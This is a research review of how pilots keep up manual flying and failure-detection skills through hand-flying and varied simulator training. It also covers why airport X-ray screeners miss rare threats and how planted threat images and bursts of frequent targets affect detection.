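Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, with low cloud and gusty wind. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. A pilot's fleet was the best predictor of accuracy, and recent practice was a better predictor than total hours or years since flight school. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots had an average sideways error of 0.12 to 0.15 dots (the units marked on the instrument), depending on their style of flying. Long-haul pilots averaged 0.24 to 0.28 dots.

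The long-haul pilots were thus about twice as far off, though on average still well inside the one dot that licensing standards allow. However, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014) that seven of 27 long-haul captains went outside the permitted limits, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. These 57 pilots probably belong to the same sample.

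All 57 pilots had four simulator events a year, so simulator training alone did not make the two groups equal. However, the first officers had apparently practised manual flying in their last two sessions, while the captains had spent more of theirs on operational decisions. The captains may therefore have lacked recent manual practice in the simulator as well as on regular flights.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two fleets fly different aircraft. The A340 is more than four times as heavy as the A320 and responds differently, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of flying a heavier aircraft from the effect of landing less often. The landings in the table do not show how long each pilot had steered by hand beforehand. Short-haul pilots also get more practice at the other tasks that come with a landing, such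 as talking to controllers and planning the descent.

These results seem to contradict Casner and colleagues' finding that steering skills survive largely intact. But Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only if it exceeded 300 feet, so they would not have recorded the small deviations that separated short-haul from long-haul pilots.

Stricter standards can also make pilots look much worse. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance fell below the US standard for an airline transport licence on all five, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. Airlines should therefore be wary of relying on pilots' own judgement of whether they need more practice.

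None of this research measured how well pilots detect failures. Ebbatson told his pilots beforehand that they would have no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. Haslbeck's pilots lost the autopilot and flight director in an obvious failure and had to fly the rest of the approach by hand. All these pilots were taking over after a failure they already knew about, which is the part of the job that depends most on manual skill.

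Better steering might still help pilots notice failures by leaving them more attention for the instruments. In *Stirring the Pot*, long-haul pilots more often moved the sidestick in two directions at once, which flight instructors discourage because it adds to the workload. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that constant corrections leave pilots with less capacity for their other tasks. Steering by hand slowed detection in the 1977 blind-landing experiment described earlier, and it might slow detection less if it took less effort. Researchers could test this by adding a silent instrument fault to the Munich approach.

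### Two accidents

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew soon remarked that they had lost the speed readings. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and all 228 people on board died when the aircraft hit the Atlantic. French investigators found that the two copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there.

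Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was landing at San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back, which put the autothrottle into a mode that did not control speed, but the crew thought it was still doing so. The aircraft slowed to 103 knots, 34 below the target, before it struck a sea wall. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Asiana let its pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights.

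Poor manual flying was only part of what went wrong in both accidents, which Haslbeck and colleagues cite as prominent examples of it. The Air France crew detected the airspeed failure within seconds, as nearly all the pilots in Casner's experiment did, but did not work out what the aircraft was doing and made the wrong inputs. The Asiana crew did not notice in time that their speed was falling. One of them was steering by hand, but this did not lead him to monitor the airspeed, because he believed the automation was controlling it.

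More manual practice might have helped both crews. It could have given the Air France pilots a better sense of how the aircraft responds to small stick movements at high altitude. The Asiana pilot would have benefited more from practising with the autothrottle off as well as the autopilot, because he would then have had to watch his speed. Many pilots practise with the autopilot off but the autothrottle on, and they may never learn to watch their speed.

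### What regulators ask for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to encourage manual practice before the Asiana accident. In January 2013 it warned airlines in a safety alert, SAFO 13002, that continuous autopilot use does not reinforce manual flying skills, and asked them to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand. In 2017 it issued SAFO 17007, asking airlines for training and policies that develop and maintain those skills. A 2022 advisory circular, AC 120-123, covers manual flying along with managing automation and monitoring the flight path. All three are voluntary guidance and do not require airlines to provide a set amount of practice.

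The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a similar position in a 2013 bulletin. According to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* by Leonidov (2025), who works for the airline VietJet Air, EASA recommended manual flying in every pilot's recurrent training and encouraged it on ordinary flights where conditions allow. Leonidov also cites a 2019 statement by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards. ICAO accepted that automation had generally made flying safer but said it had also reduced manual practice and might have weakened pilots' skills.

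The binding requirements are narrower. Wood (2004), in *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation*, a report for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, noted that British rules then required a test of manual flying only once a year, in an approach, missed approach and landing with one engine out. Regulators have since required simulator training in preventing and recovering from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally goes far outside its normal attitude or speed. But Leonidov wrote in December 2025 that the rules still did not require regular manual practice more often than the annual check, and that examiners usually see only short stretches of manual flying within a larger exercise.

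Many airlines appear to go further than the rules require. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports on a survey of 22 airlines, developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA and presented at a training conference in 2025. All the European airlines that responded said they provided manual flying training both in simulators and on ordinary flights. These are the airlines' own accounts of what they offer, and a pilot whose airline permits hand-flying may still do very little of it. The presenter, Sunjoo Advani, also described a senior examiner who struggled to fly straight and level in a mode that removes the flight computers' usual corrections, but one anecdote does not show how common the problem is.

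Leonidov proposes more frequent manual exercises and uses a forgetting curve to estimate how often pilots need them. The formula is R(t) = R(0)e^(−λt), where R is the level of skill, t the time without practice and λ the rate of forgetting. He uses Casner and colleagues' figure of a 30% decline in cognitive skill over four months, and sets the lowest acceptable level at 80% of the original. With those figures, pilots would need to practise again after about two and a half months.

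However, Casner and colleagues reported no such decline. Their 30% figure was the share of variation in navigation errors associated with daydreaming, and the four-month figure comes from the 1971 experiment. Practising every two or three months may be reasonable, but no evidence supports an interval calculated from these numbers.

Leonidov counts 73 incidents and accidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, or 56%, safety reports mentioned poor manual skill, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. This group combines pilots who noticed the problem too late with pilots who noticed it and handled it badly, so the figures cannot show whether more hand-flying would have helped or how much pilots need.

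Practice on passenger flights also carries some risk. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly calm weather. They had not selected approach mode on the flight director, so it did not prompt them to descend. When they realised this, they switched it off and continued on raw data, but the pilot could not keep the approach stable and the aircraft's tail hit the runway. Several pilots told Ebbatson that they might stray outside their limits if they switched the automation off, but that their skills would decay if they left it on. A simulator removes the first danger, but pilots use one far less often than they fly.

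No regulator appears to have tested whether its advice on manual flying helps pilots detect automation failures. The relevant studies mostly measured steering, and Casner and colleagues, who did measure responses to failures, did not assign anyone to practise. Manual flying also gives pilots no practice in checking the automation, since most of it is switched off. Wood reviewed earlier simulator research in which even direct training in verifying the automation had no effect on omission errors, so it is hard to assume that hand-flying would reduce them.

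Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines could help long-haul pilots by also assigning them short-haul routes or moving them between fleets more often. An airline that phased in this change could test fault detection at little extra cost. It would randomly choose which long-haul pilots went first, then give all of them the same simulator flight on autopilot, with a fault that triggers no warning. If the pilots who had been flying short-haul noticed the fault sooner, and raised no more false alarms on flights without a fault, that would be the first direct evidence that hand-flying on regular flights keeps pilots alert to failures as well as maintaining their manual skills.

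## Airline simulator sessions and failures that come unannounced

Airlines cannot disable instruments on a passenger flight, so pilots practise handling failures in a simulator. Most airline pilots train in one at least once or twice a year, for a day or two. Two pilots fly while an instructor sits behind them, acts as air traffic control and triggers failures from a screen. Traditional sessions follow a list of set tasks. FlightGlobal gives rejected take-offs, stall recoveries, engine-out landings and low-visibility approaches as examples.

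Regulators want standardised checks, and airlines often run training the same way. Pilots therefore know that something will fail, often what it will be, and sometimes almost exactly when. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* points out that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during take-off as an engine failure. In signal detection terms, they have lowered their criterion, so they will rarely miss a failure when one occurs.

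### Rehearsed and unrehearsed emergencies

Steve Casner and Richard Geven, who also worked on the manual flying study described above, tested the effect of this predictability with Kent Williams in 2013. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a realistic simulator. Some were presented as in the pilots' training, and others were the same emergencies presented in unfamiliar ways. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, list the events as a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind) near the ground.

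All eighteen pilots responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots responded more slowly and often struggled or made critical errors. An examiner who saw only the familiar versions would have passed everyone and could not have told which pilots would struggle with the unfamiliar ones.

Pilots were less prepared for the unfamiliar versions than for the familiar ones, and the signs of trouble were also new. Geven stressed the signs, saying that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms. Williams stressed how hard it is to stay calm and focused. These explanations call for different training, but the comparison provides no way to distinguish between them.

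An experiment by Kinney and O'Hare, which Diarra and colleagues also review, better isolates the effect of expectation. Twenty-two pilots faced a simulated engine failure with or without a warning. No pilot crashed after a warning. Without one, 54.5% landed safely and the rest crashed or tried to land on water. The unexpected failure also raised the pilots' heart rates by about nine beats a minute, and they scanned their instruments less. A pilot who looks at fewer instruments while dealing with one failure may well miss a second.

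### Surprise begins after noticing

Researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a fast reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, and it can build slowly. Diarra and colleagues note that a subtle automation failure can surprise pilots without startling them.

Startle can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Martin and colleagues had eighteen pilots fly two simulated approaches in weather that forced them to abandon the landing. On the first approach, the pilots heard a fire bell and then a loud bang. About a third flew worse after the noise, and some were slow to climb away. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* links stronger startle to slower responses on a secondary listening task during simulated in-flight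 events. This impairment follows an alarm, so practice that reduced it would not necessarily help pilots detect a fault that makes no noise.

Landman and colleagues built a model in which a pilot interprets events through a "frame", a working understanding of what is going on. The pilot keeps comparing this frame with what the aircraft does. If the mismatch passes a threshold, the pilot is surprised and has to find a better frame, which takes effort and is harder under stress. In this model, a fault causes no surprise if the mismatch it produces stays below the threshold. Training for surprise therefore mainly affects what pilots do after they notice something, unless it also helps them notice a mismatch sooner.

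### Practice that varies

In 2018 the researchers who developed this model tested whether less predictable practice prepares pilots better for a surprise. Twenty airline pilots, split into two groups of ten, trained in a moving simulator of a small twin-propeller aircraft at Delft University of Technology. Both groups spent about half an hour on fourteen practice runs in which an engine or the rudder failed.

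The researchers told the control group in advance what would fail and how to respond, and had them practise each kind of failure in a block of near-identical runs. For the other group, they mixed the kinds of failure and varied the timing, the wind and which engine failed. Before the first run of each pair, they told this group only that there would be a malfunction, then explained the fault and the correct response afterwards.

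In the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport in a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost 60% of its thrust, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. Uneven thrust tends to make the aircraft turn and roll, and below about 80 knots its control surfaces cannot counter this. To land, pilots had to either keep their speed up or use little power and descend steeply. They had practised with both failures but not with this landing problem.

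To check whether the groups differed in ways unrelated to the training, the researchers also ran a test with a fault that neither group had practised. The airspeed indicator began to read low after take-off, and the error grew by one knot every second.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway in the main test | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Named the engine failure | 9 of 10, after 22.0 seconds on average | 8 of 10, after 20.5 seconds |
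| Named the rudder failure | 5 of 10, after 10.9 seconds | 7 of 10, after 24.1 seconds |
| Named the false airspeed reading | 9 of 10, after 118 seconds | 9 of 9, after 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is large and unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.005). Four pilots in the control group lost control in the air. The researchers had moved three experienced pilots into that group to balance the two, which, if anything, should have improved its results. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost roll control during practice and may have learned from that, but the difference remained significant without them. A separate landing exercise showed no difference in manual skill between the groups, so better steering does not explain the result.

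None of the differences in how long pilots took to name the faulty system was significant, and these times measure diagnosis. Fewer pilots in the varied group named the rudder failure, but more pilots in that group landed. Afterwards, all twenty said they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Varied practice therefore helped pilots handle a problem that nearly everyone had noticed. It may also have helped them understand it, since the varied group rated the events easier to understand.

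The false airspeed reading is closer to the failures that supervisors of automation tend to miss. Pilots took about two minutes to identify it. By then, at the stated rate, the indicator would have read some 120 knots too low in an aircraft they were supposed to fly at 130 knots. They may have suspected a problem much earlier without knowing what it was. Pilots who had varied practice were 18 seconds faster on average, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. This result is compatible with a useful benefit, but the experiment does not demonstrate one for a silent fault unlike those the pilots had practised.

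### Learning to diagnose an autopilot

A 2024 experiment at Delft trained 45 Dutch general aviation pilots on the automation itself. They were qualified to fly on instruments but had no airliner qualification. After a short lesson on an autopilot, they spent two hours in the simulator learning its functions and dealing with five failures.

The pilots had to keep using whatever parts of the autopilot still worked. For example, when ice or dirt blocks the tube that measures airspeed, the autopilot can no longer climb at a chosen speed, because it would be following a false reading. It can still climb at a chosen rate, which does not depend on that sensor. Pilots who understand which functions need which sensors can work out which ones remain usable after a failure they have never seen.

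Each pilot practiced every failure twice. On the first attempt, fifteen pilots tried to solve it alone, and another fifteen tried with two hints, such as being asked whether they could find out their current heading. The last fifteen learned the fault and its solution before they started. All three groups had the full explanation by the second attempt, so they differed only in how they had reached it.

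In the test, pilots faced six failures, two familiar and four new. Four of the six came without warning. After each flight, the researchers asked the pilots what had gone wrong. Pilots who had explored with hints diagnosed 74.3% of the problems, compared with 51.4% for those who had explored alone and 48.6% for those the researchers had told in advance. (These averages fit scores out of seven better than scores out of six, so one flight may have counted twice.) Guided exploration was significantly better than each of the other methods, while unguided exploration was no better than being told.

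Both groups of explorers also received a four-step checklist, whose first step was to notice that the autopilot was behaving abnormally. The checklist was evidently not enough on its own, since the group without hints diagnosed no more faults than the group with full foreknowledge. The hints probably helped by narrowing the search, so that pilots found the reason for a failure instead of trying one thing after another.

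The two exploring groups were faster to find the best working autopilot setting, taking a little over two minutes on average, compared with 2 minutes 32 seconds for the group with foreknowledge. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the unguided group's advantage was significant, although that group had diagnosed no more faults. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of flights they solved within the time limit, the number of autopilot mode changes, reported mental effort or theory test scores. The researchers had expected exploration to help most with new failures, but they found no such pattern.

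Guided exploration also helped with new failures, unlike the more specific training in the Berlin experiments. One reason may be that the Delft pilots learned how the parts of an autopilot depend on one another, and that knowledge applies to any sensor or motor in it.

The Delft experiment did not measure when pilots first noticed a fault. The time to a solution includes noticing the fault, working out what it was and choosing a new setting, so a faster pilot may have been quicker at any of these. The pilots also all knew that more failures were likely. Since the test came straight after training, it doesn't show what pilots would remember at their next simulator session. The earlier Delft experiment has the same limitation.

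### Scenarios chosen from operational data

Airlines have been moving away from the fixed list of manoeuvres for a different reason. According to Airways Magazine, more complex aircraft bring new malfunctions, and trainers cannot build a simulator scenario for each. In the early 2010s the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, promoted evidence-based training instead. Analysts study accidents, incidents and ordinary flights to find what crews handle badly, and trainers build scenarios around it. To update the method, IATA (2021) drew on a study of accidents and incidents, its own safety database and a survey of training priorities.

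The "evidence" in the name therefore mainly concerns what to train, and it does not establish that the training works. The data are also incomplete for silent failures, because pilots cannot report a fault they never noticed, and investigators may never look for it if it did no harm. A programme that follows incident reports closely could still underestimate how often crews miss such faults.

Evidence-based training is part of a wider approach called competency-based training, in which instructors assess nine broad abilities, including communication, workload management, problem solving and manual control, by looking for specific behaviours. FlightGlobal quotes Mike Miller of Boeing, who argues that a pilot who can manage the workload of an electrical or hydraulic problem should be able to apply the same skills to a failure nobody has thought of. Few trainers would have anticipated, for example,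 the flight control computer problem that sent a JetBlue Airbus A320 into an uncontrolled descent in October 2025. Airbus said solar radiation might have affected the computer.

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, an FAA-funded review, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) also call for flexible problem-solving. But whether general skills transfer as far as Miller hopes still needs testing. The Delft results suggest that training transfers to new combinations of practised failures and to new failures of a system whose workings pilots have studied. They don't show that a pilot who manages a hydraulic failure calmly will be quicker to doubt an altimeter.

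Supporters of evidence-based training (EBT) report good results. Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025) summarises a talk by Michael Varney, head of Salient, a company that works with airlines on EBT. At one airline, the share of pilots failing their checks fell from 3.4% to 0.4% immediately after the switch to EBT. Another had 65 to 70% fewer runway safety incidents within three years. More than 90% of pilots said the training improved their confidence and competence.

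The word "immediately" is a reason for caution about the first figure. Pilots seldom improve much overnight, but a new grading system can change the failure rate in a day. The fall in runway incidents is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on instructors' grades. But Varney picked a successful airline and gave no figures for similar airlines that kept the old training, and the airline may have changed other things in those three years. He acknowledged weak points, including instructors who are unsure how to assess non-technical skills and programmes that drift back towards the old format.

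At ICAO's 2025 assembly, a paper by the United States and IFALPA (the international federation of airline pilots' associations), *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence Through Modification to ICAO Competency-Based Training*, urged caution. It criticizes the lack of trials comparing the competency-based method with conventional training, and says that instructors often grade the same performance differently. If they do, higher grades could result from a change of instructors as easily as from a change in the pilots.

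Without trials comparing the two, opponents of the method cannot claim that the old training is better. The United States has supported the underlying idea. At an earlier assembly, it joined Canada and Singapore in urging regulators to embrace competency-based or evidence-based methods, and since 1990 the FAA has let airlines adapt their training using their own data.

According to FlightGlobal, three-quarters of national regulators allow some competency-based training, but of 67 countries that answered a 2023 survey cited by the United States and IFALPA, 52% had not implemented the framework and only 10% had implemented more than half of it. In Europe, EASA's *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025) covers the move to evidence-based training. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it would begin its own review of the competency-based approach in 2026. If that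 review looks only at check results and instructors' grades, it will provide little evidence of whether pilots notice automation failures.

### A pilot who expects trouble

Pilots in a simulator expect faults, as nuclear operators do in their simulator tests, however well the instructor hides when the faults will occur. So even the surprise events in Casner, Geven and Williams's experiment were only partly surprising.

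In a 2017 survey by de Boer and Hurts, pilots reported about three automation surprises a year. For someone who flies 600 hours a year, that is one every 200 hours. An instructor who causes one every 20 minutes makes them 600 times as frequent. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose each look at the instruments yields an impression of how abnormal they are, and that a fault raises this impression by d standard deviations on average. The best criterion for reporting a fault, measured in standard deviations above the normal average, is then

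x = d/2 + ln(B)/d,

where B is the odds against a fault divided by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Suppose a fault is fairly visible (d = 3) and a pilot considers a miss 100 times worse than a false alarm. If a fault is present at one look in ten, as might happen in a simulator, a pilot using the best criterion catches 99% of faults and raises false alarms at 24% of normal looks. If faults are 600 times rarer, as on an ordinary flight, the pilot using the best criterion catches only 55% and raises false alarms at 0.2% of normal looks. The pilot catches far fewer faults on the ordinary flight despite being equally able to tell a fault from a normal state in both cases. The percentages are only illustrative because the fault's visibility, the relative weight of a miss and the simulator fault rate are invented.

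The calculation assumes that pilots look equally often in both settings. If they look less when they expect no trouble, as people did in the engine-monitoring experiments, the gap will be wider. Better acting by the instructor or a more realistic cockpit would not close it, because the gap comes from pilots' correct belief that failures are common in simulators.

Airlines can also train monitoring directly, for example by teaching pilots to announce each change of autopilot mode and to put off paperwork while the aircraft is climbing or descending. Hancock and colleagues think crews may catch some unusual events early by watching for anomalies as they develop. Halldale reports Varney's view that anticipation, monitoring and response separate strong crews from weak ones in observations of ordinary flights. That supports trying to teach these habits, but strong crews may monitor well because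 they are good at the job generally. Wood reviewed earlier research in which training in verifying automation left omission errors unchanged, so teaching these habits may not work.

Months after the monitoring course, observers on ordinary flights could record whether pilots still make the checks they learned when no simulator puts them on guard. Pilots may behave better with an observer in the cockpit, and making a check does not guarantee detecting a fault. The Berlin students, for example, looked at readings without taking them in. Even so, if pilots had stopped making the checks after three months, the airline would know that the course's effect had not lasted.

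The expectation problem weakens the case for varied sessions much less when their purpose is to train diagnosis and response. In both Delft experiments, all the groups knew they were in a simulator and had just practised with failures, so a general expectation of trouble cannot easily explain why one group did so much better than another. The expectation does inflate overall performance, especially at noticing failures. Many real failures, however, are obvious when they happen, as in the JetBlue descent, and the Air France crew knew within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. For failures like these, an airline has good reason to replace some predictable drills with varied ones and to let pilots work out faults with hints before hearing the answer. For a fault that gives no warning, the same training can help only after something has made the pilot suspicious.

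## Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

Airport screeners get plenty of practice because they spend much of every shift looking at X-ray images of bags. In most experiments on screening, no machine helps them look. If they miss threats because threats are rare, neither lost skill nor reliance on automation can explain it. Security screening is also one of the few jobs in which employers plant faults in live work. Pilots and control room operators meet planted faults in a simulator, where they expect them, but a screener may find a planted gun in a real passenger's bag.

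### Missing what seldom appears

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had twelve people look for tools in cluttered images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

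Wolfe and colleagues gave people common targets to find along with rare ones, to see whether this would keep them alert, but it did not help them find the rare ones. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of the images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of a mobile game about airport screening and found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see, and misses in a game have no real consequences. But the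 gap is very large, and detection again depended on how common each item was, even though illegal items as a group were not rare.

In 2007 Wolfe's group had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when they appeared in 2% of bags than when they appeared in half. In easier tasks, some misses occur because people press the "no target" key so often that they press it even when they have seen the target. In the luggage task, people still missed more of the rare weapons when the researchers made them wait before answering, so these slips do not explain the misses.

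### The same skill with a different criterion

The earlier signal detection calculation for pilots also works for screeners. Suppose a screener knows that a share p of bags contain a threat and considers a miss exactly as bad as a false alarm. Measured from the midpoint between the average harmless bag and the average threat, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is then

c = ln((1 − p)/p)/d′,

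where d′ is the screener's sensitivity in standard deviations. A screener with a sensitivity of 2.5 would get these results:

| Bags containing a threat | Criterion (c) | Threats caught | Harmless bags stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% |

In 1,000 bags with ten threats, this screener catches about three threats and stops one harmless bag. With the criterion from the top row, the screener would catch nine threats but stop about 105 harmless bags. If missing a threat and stopping a harmless bag are equally bad, the screener's current criterion is better because it produces about eight errors instead of about 106.

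No airport considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. At 1% prevalence, a miss has to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the criterion in the top row. If one bag in a million contained a bomb, a miss would have to be about a million times as bad to justify the same criterion. That ratio may be fair for a bomb on an aircraft, but a screener who has stopped hundreds of suspicious bags and found nothing dangerous will have trouble acting on it.

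The experiments mostly agree with this account. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The shift in criterion did not differ significantly between professionals and novices.

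The true shift in criterion may be smaller than estimated, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, only a great deal of missing evidence could cancel an effect this large.

The criterion also shifts the other way when targets are common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, even though that was nearly always the right answer. So the prevalence effect is more than a habit of giving the usual answer too quickly.

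Screeners miss rare threats partly because they search less of each image, as well as because they adopt a stricter criterion. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. The formula treats a bag as a single impression, but a screener who stops searching early may never look at the knife. Similarly, people in the engine-monitoring experiments failed to look at gauges they could read.

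Researchers often tell participants after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion moved further in studies that did this, probably because people learned how rare targets were from being told repeatedly that nothing was there. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the prevalence effect among 106 people who received feedback but no reliable effect on misses among 98 who did not. An airport screener who clears a bag seldom learns what was in it, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem at real checkpoints.

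### Short bursts of frequent weapons

In the 2007 luggage experiments, Wolfe's group also tested several ways to reduce the effect, which are listed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The group had two people search together, made people answer more slowly, added common targets, mixed categories of different rarity, and put several targets in one image. None of these helped people find more of the rare targets.

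The only successful method was a short burst of bags, half of which contained a weapon. It came between long stretches in which weapons were rare and people searched without feedback on their answers. During the burst, the image stayed on the screen after each answer, and the computer circled any weapon in red and showed whether the person had found it. The guns and knives in the burst differed from those in the long stretches.

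After the burst, people caught more of the rare weapons, even though they were again working without feedback. They also raised more false alarms, which suggests that the burst had made them more willing to report a weapon rather than better at telling weapons from harmless items. The combination of feedback during the burst and none afterwards matters because people seem to judge how common weapons are from the bags they get feedback on, and weapons were common in those bags.

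Wolfe's group later tried the method with 125 newly trained US airport screeners, as part of the final evaluation of their training. The screeners searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks and the last, at most 5% of bags contained a threat and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat and the screeners received full feedback. They missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare, even without feedback, so the prevalence effect does not depend entirely on feedback. They did better in the last block than in the first three, and used a looser criterion for reporting a threat.

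This is good evidence that the burst works on people trained for the job, at least for the length of one block. However, all the screeners had the burst at the same point, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They also knew they were being assessed, and they were not tested again the following week. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a larger online experiment in which 803 people judged images of skin lesions in blocks of 80. Again, the prevalence and feedback in one block affected decisions in the next. Both experiments show an effect that lasts for minutes, but they give little evidence about whether it would last through a month of shifts.

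This result helps to explain why the ten-minute manual block worked in the engine-monitoring experiments. The people searching luggage were already working without automation, and a burst of targets still helped them. It therefore seems more likely that the manual block worked partly by making people expect faults, and that manual work without faults would help less.

### Scattering the planted targets

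A burst of practice trials takes a screener away from the queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether planted targets work as well when they appear one at a time as they do in a burst. Students searched displays of twelve shapes for a T among Ls. Both groups completed 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. One group also had a burst of 50 extra trials in the middle, half of them with a T. The other had 50 extra trials, each with a T, scattered throughout. Both groups received feedback only on the extra trials.

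The two methods improved detection in the ordinary trials about equally. But the scattered version planted two targets for every real one, which raised the share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%. An airport would struggle to plant threats in a comparable share of passengers' bags without slowing the queue.

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter they planted. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. When a letter made up only a fifth of the planted targets, people found slightly more of the real ones, and the improvement grew with the letter's share. The two missed alarms in the Berlin students' training had a similarly specific effect.

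Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests why. The 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without it. With planting, they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but in both conditions they looked at about 17 of the 24 shapes on average before giving up. This search order helps only if the next real target looks like the planted ones.

Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets improve sensitivity, because people found more targets without raising more false alarms. The evidence is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because false alarms were too rare to calculate sensitivity properly. If a person catches 68% of targets with a false alarm rate of 1%, loosening the criterion enough to catch 75.6% would raise the false alarm rate only to about 1.8%, an increase that is easy to miss.

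In the last experiment, the researchers gave feedback on the planted targets to only about half of the 81 students. Planting targets helped with or without feedback, so it probably works mainly by making targets seem more common. Students in the feedback group did better overall, which the researchers attribute partly to motivation. But the group's advantage was not significantly larger in the block with planted targets than in the one without, so these students may simply have been better searchers.

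An alternative to inserting targets is to have two people check each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting targets did not improve sensitivity over double checking. But an airport may not be able to afford a second screener for every machine, and planting images costs little once the software is in place.

### Threat image projection

Airports have planted threats for years using a system called threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message says that the threat was fictional. If the screener clears it, a message says that they missed a planted threat. The software records the result, and the screener then checks the real bag.

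According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require the system, and employers have mainly used it for training and to monitor individual screeners. A screener whose score falls below a set standard in any month has to take remedial training. Employers of control room operators have no such score.

Monthly scores can still be unreliable. A screener who catches 80% of planted threats on average and sees 40 in a month could easily score anywhere from 67% to 93% that month by chance alone. The score also counts only hits, so managers need to look at false alarms too.

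Whether the system helps screeners catch real weapons is much less certain. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others in which threat detection rose in airports that had adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Becker and colleagues give no figures and do not say whether the threats were planted images or physical test items. This matters because screeners who see planted images every day can be expected to get better at finding them. The higher detection could also reflect better training or management at airports that adopt new technology.

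The fairest test would be to randomly assign airports to use the system or go without it, then have inspectors hide real objects, such as a disabled gun, in bags at both groups of airports. If any government has run such a test, it may not have published the results. US performance data on the system are classified.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure comes from undercover tests at US checkpoints in 2015, in which inspectors got banned items through in 67 of 70 attempts. US airports were already planting threat images by then, so the practice had not solved the problem. But the inspectors tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, and screeners might have done even worse on bags if no images had been planted.

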